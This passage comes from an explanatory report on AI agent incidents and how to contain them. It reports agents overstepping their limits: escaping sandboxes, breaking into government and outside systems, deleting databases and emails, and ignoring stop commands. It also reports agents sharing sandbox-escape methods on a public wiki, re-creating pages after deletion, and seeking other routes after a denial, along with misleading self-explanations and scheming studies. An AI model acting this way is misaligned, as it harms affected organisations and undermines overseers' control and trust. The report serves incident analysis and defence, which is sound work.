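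More cases came from outside Australia. According to Lidovky.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje*, OpenAI confirmed a New York Times report that its agents had visited US federal websites, and disclosed that agents had posted 53 users' images on image-sharing sites. The users had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, but presumably did not expect an agent to publish it.

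News coverage soon described weaker cases in the same language as the Medicare break-in. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reported that rogue agents had "hacked into" US government websites and infiltrated the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI says its agents obtained only public information from the federal sites. Smalley and Greig describe a failed attempt on the Department of Education's website and the copying of public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Readers who had just learned about the Medicare break-in had little reason to expect that these cases were weaker.

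OpenAI's review, which started after the Hugging Face attack, would probably have found many of these cases without the publicity. Public attention may have affected when OpenAI disclosed them and how closely people read each disclosure.

Competitors also came under scrutiny. According to *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026), a Senate inquiry asked both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would report any such case "within a matter of days, or sooner".

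Services Australia had not noticed the break-in, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have come to light without the email. Much of the backlash therefore fell on a company that had reported itself. Another company might conclude that keeping quiet, or disclosing only the facts that help it, is safer, although the history of Cruise is a good argument against selective disclosure.

### Cruise: an incomplete account of one injury

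Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the department's suspension order, the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety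 information.

Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video, and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a report published in January 2024, the firm concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The firm did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone.

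The report also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October, yet those who attended did not mention it, planning instead to let the video "speak for itself". Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision, which a human driver had caused. Even after staff had seen the full video, Cruise kept giving the press an account that left out the dragging.

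Cruise was right about who caused the collision, just as OpenAI was right that its agent saw no individual medical records. Such facts are worth stating, but they cannot replace the facts the affected party needs. The regulator had to decide whether a car that might drag an injured person should stay on the road, and information about the first collision did little to help it decide.

Cruise halted driverless operations across the United States within days of the suspension. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December of that year.

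The incomplete disclosure was one of several causes. Cruise was losing a great deal of money, and General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition when it withdrew. California had already told Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine. The dragging alone was serious enough to justify a suspension. But to resume operations after a safety failure, a company needs the regulator to believe its account of the repair, and Cruise had badly damaged its credibility.

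### PocketOS: when the victim tells the story

At PocketOS, by contrast, the victim went public while it still needed help. Jer Crane named Railway, Cursor and Anthropic's model in his post about the deletion. Several news outlets covered the story, and the OECD's incident database listed it.

Crane was a small customer of three much larger suppliers. He could not force Railway to search for a copy of his data, but a widely read post could put pressure on the company not to leave his request in a support queue. Railway restored the data soon after he published the post, once he and its chief executive were in touch. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the post helped.

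The customer who had deleted the wrong Railway volume eleven days earlier asked for help on Railway's forum instead, apparently without success. If Railway's disaster backups could also have restored that volume, the main difference was that the chief executive got involved in Crane's case. A supplier that handles emergencies this way gives its other customers a reason to complain in public too.

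Because Crane wrote when things looked worst, his post also left readers with an early version of the facts, including the 30-hour outage and the apparent loss of three months of data. Corrections usually get less attention than the original story, so a supplier has good reason to find out what it can recover before a customer feels the need to publish.

Crane wrote in the title that the agent had "confessed in writing". This made an effective headline because it gave readers a culprit that had admitted everything. The overpowered token, the immediate deletion and the missing outside backup were at least as important, but they are harder to describe in a headline and involve several companies, including Crane's own.

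### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When someone asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model generates a likely answer from the session record and the question. It usually has no separate memory of the process that produced the command, so its explanation is mostly an inference from the log, as any other reader's would be.

The question also affects the answer. A user who asks an agent why it broke its rules is telling it that it did, and developers train models to be agreeable and to admit mistakes. The agent will probably apologise and go through the rules one by one, regardless of what actually led it to run the command.

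A model can give a correct answer and then wrongly describe how it reached it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, the method taught in school, although it had not used that method.

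Models may have some insight into themselves. In later experiments at Anthropic, Claude sometimes noticed an idea that researchers had planted in its internal activity. The best model did so only about a fifth of the time, which is far too rarely to rely on in an incident investigation.

Agents are also unreliable about facts that an investigator can check. Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that his database could not be rolled back.

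An agent's explanation can still suggest where to look, as the PocketOS agent's did. But an investigator should give more weight to the files the agent opened, the commands it sent, and any reasoning it recorded before the deletion. Rerunning the session with one detail changed, as Anthropic did after its PyPI incident, is better still. If removing the stray token or rewording the task changes what the agent does, that is evidence about the cause.

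### Grok: when the output is already public

Some agents publish whatever they produce. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly when users tag it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company had no time to decide whom to tell, because the faulty action, its first effect and the publicity happened together. Users took screenshots, so the posts kept circulating after they were deleted.

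xAI stopped Grok's text replies on X later that day and published an explanation on 12 July. It apologised and blamed a change to the software around the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The change had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. As a result, xAI said, Grok repeated the extremist views of some of the users who tagged it.

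xAI's explanation is better evidence than an agent's confession, because xAI says it found the responsible instructions by testing them separately. Journalists had earlier quoted Grok's own explanation, that Musk's recent changes had turned down its "woke filters". That explanation has the same weaknesses as the PocketOS agent's apology.

xAI's account still leaves questions. Two days before the posts, the company had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. It removed the line on the day of the posts, which suggests that its staff suspected more than old code. It is also a stretch to call the failure independent of the model. The instructions did not mention Hitler, and a model with stronger habits of refusal might have received the same text and been merely rude.

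The deployer of a public agent can do little about publicity after a failure, so most of the protection has to come before the agent posts. xAI could have tested the changed instructions on a sample of hostile posts before releasing them, or used software to hold back replies that praised Hitler. A company that uses an agent to answer customers on social media has the same problem on a smaller scale.

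Governments reacted within a day. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked after the bot also insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. Commercial damage is harder to find. On 14 July, less than a week after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had probably been preparing it for months, but they still announced it despite the publicity.

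## How fast, how far and how often failures grow

In 2012 a software error cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the Medicare break-in for almost three months. Three simple models help explain why failures differ so much in how fast they do damage, how many others they reach and how often they happen. The models are only illustrations that leave out a great deal, and for most organisations nobody knows what numbers to put into them.

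### Speed

When an error does harm at a steady rate, the damage is:

D = r × T

D is the total damage, r is the damage done per minute, and T is the number of minutes the harm lasts. T includes the time to detect the failure and the time to stop it.

Knight's error is a good example because the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it in detail. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight was introducing new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, orders reaching that server activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code no longer detected when it had filled an order, because in 2005 Knight had moved the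 part that counted shares and had not retested the rest.

The router therefore kept trading, and turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after ten minutes would have limited the loss to about $100 million.

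From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old code and reported an error. The market did not open until 9:30, so Knight had a chance to fix the error before it lost any money. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff could see a huge position building up in an internal account, but the monitoring tool did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm. A warning shortens T only if somebody acts on it. After OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, too, the test continued for another week.

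The internal account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would probably have halted the router within seconds. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013), slightly more than the error cost in an average minute.

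AI developers have recently begun to publish their own detection times. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This test somewhat favours the system, because OpenAI already knew what kind of attack it had to catch. Better evidence comes from a live case in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

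Stopping the activity also takes time. When the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models in July, it contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. That is quick for a security team, but an hour of losses at Knight's rate would total about $600 million.

Harm is rarely as steady as the formula assumes. The malicious package that Claude uploaded to PyPI ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, an average of one every four minutes. At a steady rate, removing it after 15 minutes would have spared about 11 of them. But some were automatic scanners, which tend to install new packages soon after they appear, so removing it at that point might have spared fewer.

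### Damage done in a single act

If someone had alerted Jer Crane one second after the PocketOS deletion, the database would still have been gone. The formula needs another term for harm of this kind:

D = L + r × T

L is the loss from the initial act. Faster detection reduces only r × T. To reduce L, an organisation needs either a limit in place before the act or a way to undo it afterwards.

The PocketOS incident caused both kinds of harm. The deletion caused the initial loss, L, and the car-rental firms' costs then kept growing until somebody found out that Railway had disaster backups. A way to undo damage is therefore much more useful if people know about it before they need it.

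Some losses cannot be undone. If a stranger copies a private document, the owner cannot take the information back. A stolen password is less serious in this respect, because the owner can replace it and make the copy useless.

A company can work out which kind of harm to expect by asking what the agent could do in the first ten seconds of a failure. Good monitoring may be enough if the worst outcome is a few bad emails. But if the company could lose its customer database in that time, monitoring will mostly help it investigate afterwards.

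### Reach

Let R be the average number of further people, agents or systems that each affected one misleads or damages. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. If R is 0.5, an error affects one person or system to begin with, then half of one on average, then a quarter, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives a total of 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. Small changes in R matter much more as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

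When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something stops it, such as a person, a filter or a lack of anyone left to mislead. With R at 2, an error would reach more than 1,000 people or systems in nine rounds.

The total is only an average. Suppose R is 0.9 and the number of others each agent misleads follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. About 41% of errors would then mislead nobody else, while a few would reach far more than ten. A company whose first few errors did not spread therefore has little evidence that its R is low.

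There seem to be no published measurements of R for agents at work. The experiments by Xie and colleagues come closest. The error spread easily, soon reaching every agent in most of their small teams, but those teams were too small to show how far it would have gone in a larger organisation.

R is the number of other agents that come across an error multiplied by the share of them that act on it. Suppose 20 agents read a false note and each has a 4% chance of acting on it and writing a similar note. R is then 0.8, and the expected total is 5 false notes, including the first. If the company adds ten more agents of the same quality, 30 agents read each note, so R rises to 1.2 and the error can keep spreading even though no agent has become less reliable.

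Shared memory lets a failure reach more agents, because every agent that searches the store can find a false note until someone removes it. Leftover access works similarly. In one OpenAI test, a model created a new administrator credential using material left behind from a break-in by earlier agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The shared store can belong to someone outside the company. OpenAI's agents also used a German programming wiki to exchange information, including ways out of their sandboxes. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, and that one agent made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Because the agents could replace deleted pages, deletion was a less reliable way to limit how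 many agents saw the notes. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the wiki. The researchers who found the pages took this as a sign that OpenAI had noticed the agents and shut them down.

Identical agents raise the second part of R. If one agent has accepted a false statement, another copy of the same model with the same instructions will probably accept it too. An agent may accept only 4% of all false statements, but its copies may accept nearly all of that same 4%. Once one copy accepts such a statement, R can be far higher than an estimate based on the 4% average.

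### The repair loop

Trying to fix an error can also make it grow. Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working correctly, and those servers then began running the faulty old code as well.

This was a reasonable step, since engineers often go back to the previous version when new software causes trouble. It failed because the staff had wrongly blamed the new code, when the fault was in the code it was supposed to replace.

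The mistake also shows why Knight's average loss of $10 million a minute is only a rough guide. The SEC does not say when the staff removed the code. If they did so after 20 minutes, and every server lost money equally fast, Knight would have lost about $42 million before the attempted repair and about $418 million in the 25 minutes after it.

An AI agent can get into the same kind of loop:

1. The agent makes an error because it misunderstands the system.
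2. It sees that something has gone wrong and looks for the cause.
3. It bases its repair on the same misunderstanding, so the repair damages something else.
4. It now has two faults to explain, and its own wrong diagnosis is part of the text it is working from.

An agent can attempt several repairs before an engineer has read the first error message. A repair can also destroy data needed for recovery. For example, an agent that restores an old backup over a damaged database may erase recent records that somebody could still have saved.

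Well-documented cases of an agent making its own error worse in this way are hard to find. The PocketOS deletion is close, but that agent was trying to get past an obstacle, not to fix an earlier mistake of its own. For now, there is better evidence that humans fall into the repair loop than that AI agents do.

The formula for reach also applies to repairs, with R as the chance that a repair fails multiplied by the average number of new faults a failed repair creates. If 30% of an agent's repairs fail and each failure creates two new faults, R is 0.6, and one fault becomes 2.5 on average, counting the original. If each failure creates four new faults, R is 1.2, and the number of faults tends to grow even though most repairs work. Making the agent ask for help after one failed repair would end the loop in either case.

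### Frequency

Most incident reports give the number of failures but not the number of tasks that went well. Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests is an exception. Of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six involved break-ins at outside organisations, or about 4.3 per 100,000.

A rate this low can still produce incidents regularly. If f is the chance that one run goes wrong and n is the number of runs, the chance of at least one failure is:

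1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This formula assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that one run's failure doesn't affect whether another fails. Anthropic's were not, since four of the six hit the same company, all in the test with the matching name. That test was likely to go wrong repeatedly, but a test with a different target could not have caused the same incident however often Anthropic ran it.

One rough correction is to count the three incidents instead of the six runs:

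| Number of runs | Chance of at least one, counting six independent runs | Chance of at least one, counting three independent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 88% |

Even three is arguably too many, because all three incidents depended on the same misunderstanding about internet access.

When failures share a cause, an organisation should expect long quiet periods and then several incidents at once. A good record is therefore less reassuring, because even ten thousand successful runs of one task are little evidence that a new task has no hidden fault. A team large enough to handle one incident at a time may also be too small when a fault does appear.

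Three incidents are also a very small sample. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

The choice of denominator matters even more. If the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched later include its four known incidents, the rate is about one in 120 million. The original 141,006 runs had three incidents, or about one in 47,000, which is more than 2,500 times as high. Those runs were tests in which Claude had a hacking task and fewer safeguards, while the transcripts cover a much broader set of its work.

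An ordinary company can't learn from either figure how often its support agent will invent a policy or delete a file. It needs its own records of how many tasks the agent attempted and how many went wrong, with separate figures for tasks in which the agent could change important data.

### What the public counts measure

Several organisations publish counts of AI incidents. Their totals range from a few dozen to many thousands, mainly because they count different things.

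Editors of the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Many involved scams or political deepfakes, and Atherton put only 11 in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Some of those 11 were not agent errors, including a ransomware attack that used a language model and a case involving phishing sites that, according to Google, a criminal group built with the Gemini model.

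Atherton warns that these groups do not measure how often harm occurs. The batch contains many cases from Kosovo because Atherton chose to search for older reports there. Entries can also arrive late. This batch includes the March data exposure at Meta, but several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff. A rise from one quarter to the next may therefore mean only that the editors have caught up on older incidents.

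The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger, with about 18,700 entries in early November 2026. Software collects them from the news, and AI writes an explanation of why each one qualifies. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Poland's purchase of military drones is on the list, although it has harmed nobody, according to its entry. Two entries from 30 October describe the same $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, one as an AI-driven hack and the other as not involving AI.

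Both databases depend heavily on the press, which prefers stories that are new, dramatic or about well-known companies. An agent that deletes a law professor's notes can become international news, while one that corrupts a supplier's invoices probably will not. News coverage is also a poor way to measure trends. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to get more attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share depends on how much else journalists write about AI, so it does not show whether agents are becoming safer.

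In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, tried to avoid the bias towards news by collecting 3.4 million posts from the social network X. The posts mentioned AI trouble and included an image or a link to a chat. The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from the developer's or deployer's, and for related behaviour such as open disobedience. After filtering the posts with language models and removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026.

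An incident needed at least 5 points out of 9 to qualify. About three-quarters scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. In the only incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used programming library.

The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. The model they chose, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But they chose it because it did best of nine models on those same posts, so it would probably agree a little less on new ones.

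Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the initial screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming is unlikely to explain the whole increase. There is no figure for how much work people gave to agents. If that also rose about fivefold, the rate of incidents per task did not change. The growth is good evidence that more people were running into such behaviour, but weaker evidence that the agents were getting worse.

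Later figures make the trend less clear. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the centre's Loss of Control Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure. The June figure must therefore have been well below the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March, so either the number of incidents fell during the spring or the counting method changed.

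Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 and thinks this is an underestimate. For an incident to be counted, someone has to notice it, recognise that it matters and post about it on X. Most of the people who posted were software developers. Staff at a bank or hospital may see just as many errors but are much less likely to post screenshots of them. *Agent Meltdowns* also found that agents often failed to tell the user about unsafe actions, so some errors go unnoticed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper that favours wider use of such methods, accepts that relying purely on public information has "real limits".

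Totals can change enormously depending on what counts as one incident. The OECD monitor records the centre's study of nearly 700 cases as a single event, under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses stricter selection and lists only 44 cases, all clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence would probably not be on the list.

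OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is the number of organisations it had notified by 26 September 2026, not the number of break-ins. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also sends a notice when it cannot tell whether the information was meant to be public. On the other hand, an organisation attacked by many agents still counts once, and OpenAI expected to send more notices as its review continued.

The number of incidents a developer finds can depend heavily on how hard it searches. For the review, OpenAI was using about 7,000 advanced AI chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and AI systems picked out possible cases for people to examine. Few companies could afford that, and without such a search the Medicare break-in might never have been found. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclose would be a mistake, because a developer that searched less would have fewer to disclose.

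Companies that sell security products for agents also publish surveys, which often ask managers whether an agent has ever done something unintended. Surveys can pick up incidents that never reach the press or social media. But these companies benefit from alarming results, and they choose the questions and often the respondents. "Unintended" can also mean anything from a badly worded email to a deleted database.

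A yes-or-no survey question counts companies that have had a failure, so the share answering yes rises as companies use agents more, even if the agents are just as reliable. At a rate of 4.3 independent failures per 100,000 runs, 35% of companies would answer yes if each had 10,000 runs, and 99% would if each had 100,000. A survey would be much more informative if it also asked how many tasks the agents had carried out and what the worst failure had cost.

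## What contains an incident

A company can limit the harm from an agent's error before the agent acts, while the harm continues, or afterwards. In the speed model above, measures taken before the agent acts mostly reduce L, the loss from the first act, while monitoring and stop mechanisms reduce T, the time the harm lasts. Delayed deletion and backups let the company recover part of L. Most of these measures existed before AI agents, but some work less well with agents than with people.

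### Credentials and identities

The surest way to keep an agent from deleting a database is to give it only credentials that don't permit it. This keeps a failure from spreading through permissions and shared systems. If the company also blocks network connections except to approved addresses, the agent is less able to reach other organisations.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI systems on 20 August 2026, after several incidents involving AI models. According to Damore's summary, the advice recommends that each agent have its own identity and limited, short-lived credentials.

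Short-lived tokens are safer because tokens get left in forgotten files. The PocketOS agent used a long-lived token that Jer Crane had created for another purpose. If the token had expired after an hour, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now offers AI tools a connection that uses short-lived credentials. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool may reach, and no token stays on the computer. But this protects only customers whose agents use that connection and can't reach an older token.

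Narrow access takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments for its coding agent, Claude Code, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A developer who keeps running into refusals may create a broader token. Agents can also grant too much access when they set it up for others. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check caught the mismatch.

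Giving an agent its own identity does not prevent failures by itself, but it lets the company restrict, trace and cut off that agent without affecting the rest. Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research agents used the same credential for the internal package service. That credential let them write to the service, so they could build their message board without breaking in. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work after the outage in early July. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving an agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. With such an identity, Kiro would not have needed to inherit an engineer's access at Amazon. The protection fails when an agent uses somebody else's token, as in the PocketOS deletion, which looked to Railway like any other authorised request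 from the customer.

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who used to lead machine learning ethics at X, thinks public debate gives these limits too little attention. She told reporters that talk of a "big off switch" lets the industry avoid the structural problem of agents getting tools and credentials they do not need (Zee News' *AI goes rogue?*). The PocketOS case supports her, since no off switch could have worked within nine seconds. The Hugging Face attack supports her less, because those agents went on to acquire credentials nobody had given them.

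### Keeping test systems apart

An organisation can also contain an incident by separating its test environment from production. If nothing connects the two, even a destructive command run in the test environment does little harm. Replit's separate databases work this way.

Shared services are usually the weak point. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the package service did. The company now puts high-risk work behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines, so a single flaw should not let an agent out.

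Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation of an unreleased model that lacks its usual cybersecurity safeguards. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and to tell it to stop and report if it succeeds (Anthropic, August 2026). Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for one outside the test environment. These checks take time, and some tests are realistic only with an internet connection. An ordinary company can do a simpler check by searching its test environment for files or settings that contain production credentials.

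### Human approval and approval fatigue

A person who must approve an agent's actions can stop it from running a command, posting an answer or emailing a customer. Approval can therefore block several of the ways a failure spreads, but only if the person pays attention. People who see many requests tend to stop looking closely at them, which is called approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused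 it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, a model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the total to 943.

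Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer protecting a live database would probably refuse more than 13.6% of the time. The decline over a session is more likely to carry over to real work, where people may see hundreds of prompts a day.

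In an independent study, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than those who did not. This may be because the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts. The sample was not representative, but the result is a reason to doubt that warning people about the risk will make them read the prompts more carefully.

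The wording of an approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the software approved actions automatically, often because the user had turned the prompts off. In 31, which overlap with the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits every command in the script.

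People seem to read requests more carefully when they understand what they are deciding. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to. Still, a company should probably ask for approval rarely and describe the consequence instead of the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and two are irreversible, asking only about those two would reduce the requests a person sees from 200 to two.

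The prompt also has to come from software that has accurate information about what the action will do. At PocketOS, Railway's system had that information, but the agent was wrong about what it was deleting.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This limits the number of attempts, but it returns the decision to a person who may be tired of prompts. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

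### Limits on rate, spending and rollout

Some limits take effect only after a failure has begun. Suppose a support agent wrongly pays a C$650 refund every ten minutes for twelve hours overnight, for a total of C$46,800. A daily cap of C$5,000 would stop it after seven refunds, at C$4,550. A cap on messages would similarly limit how many customers or other agents receive a false statement.

A cap can also block legitimate work. An airline that cancels a day of flights has to pay far more refunds than usual, so somebody must be able to raise the limit quickly. A cap also has to be connected to something that can stop the activity, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit was not. It gives no protection against a single destructive act.

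An automatic cut-off can respond to the scale of an action as well as its rate. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Sherlock suggests sending agents' requests through a gateway that checks for spikes in activity or unusually large data transfers. Choosing the threshold is difficult because a legitimate migration can look much like a mass deletion.

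Gradual rollout limits how many people an error reaches before somebody notices it. The NCSC advises organisations to begin with clearly defined pilots and expand only once these are on solid foundations, according to DIGIT. But a small pilot can miss a rare error. If a support agent invents a rule in 2% of its answers, a pilot of 50 answers has a 36% chance of containing no invented rule. With 150 answers, the chance falls to 5%. Somebody also has to check the answers against the real policy, since an invented rule can look normal.

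OpenAI paused a model because of its behaviour inside the company, then brought it back in stages. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught far more of the bad actions than before, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI rated the missed actions as low severity. This is a sensible test before a return, but it covers only kinds of misbehaviour the company has already seen.

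### Stopping an agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost this instruction during context compaction, in which the software shortens the older part of a session to make room for more text. It began deleting emails from a Gmail inbox and continued despite Yue's repeated messages to stop.

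Yue could not stop the agent from a phone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue's post: "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." Ending the program on that computer stopped the agent. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it had deleted hundreds of emails by then.

The messages only gave the agent instructions, whereas ending the program took away its ability to act. Yue owned the computer and could reach it in time. An employee whose agent runs in a distant data centre needs a control that can end the program remotely.

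Even a working stop button may not stop everything an agent has started. If the agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. The article also reports NCSC advice that emergency controls may have to cut network access and the link to the machines running the model, as well as stopping the agent's own processes.

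Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which the organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. The organisation should repeat the drill with several agents working together. OpenAI's search for every version of its research model, which took until 29 July, suggests why drills are useful, since a company that had practised would have known where to look.

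Someone also needs the authority to use the control. Earlier NCSC guidance, which New Business reproduces, says that organisations should decide who can stop an agent before they connect it to real systems, and that these people should have the power and the incentive to intervene. If managers punish an engineer who mistakenly halted an order-processing agent and lost a night's orders, the next person on call will wait for more evidence before stopping it. The carrier crews that Rochlin and colleagues studied avoided this problem by not penalising a sailor who stopped flights needlessly.

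### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

After misjudging the alert of 27 June and learning of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI rewrote its escalation rules. Its technical report describes four main changes:

- Monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
- The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
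- If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
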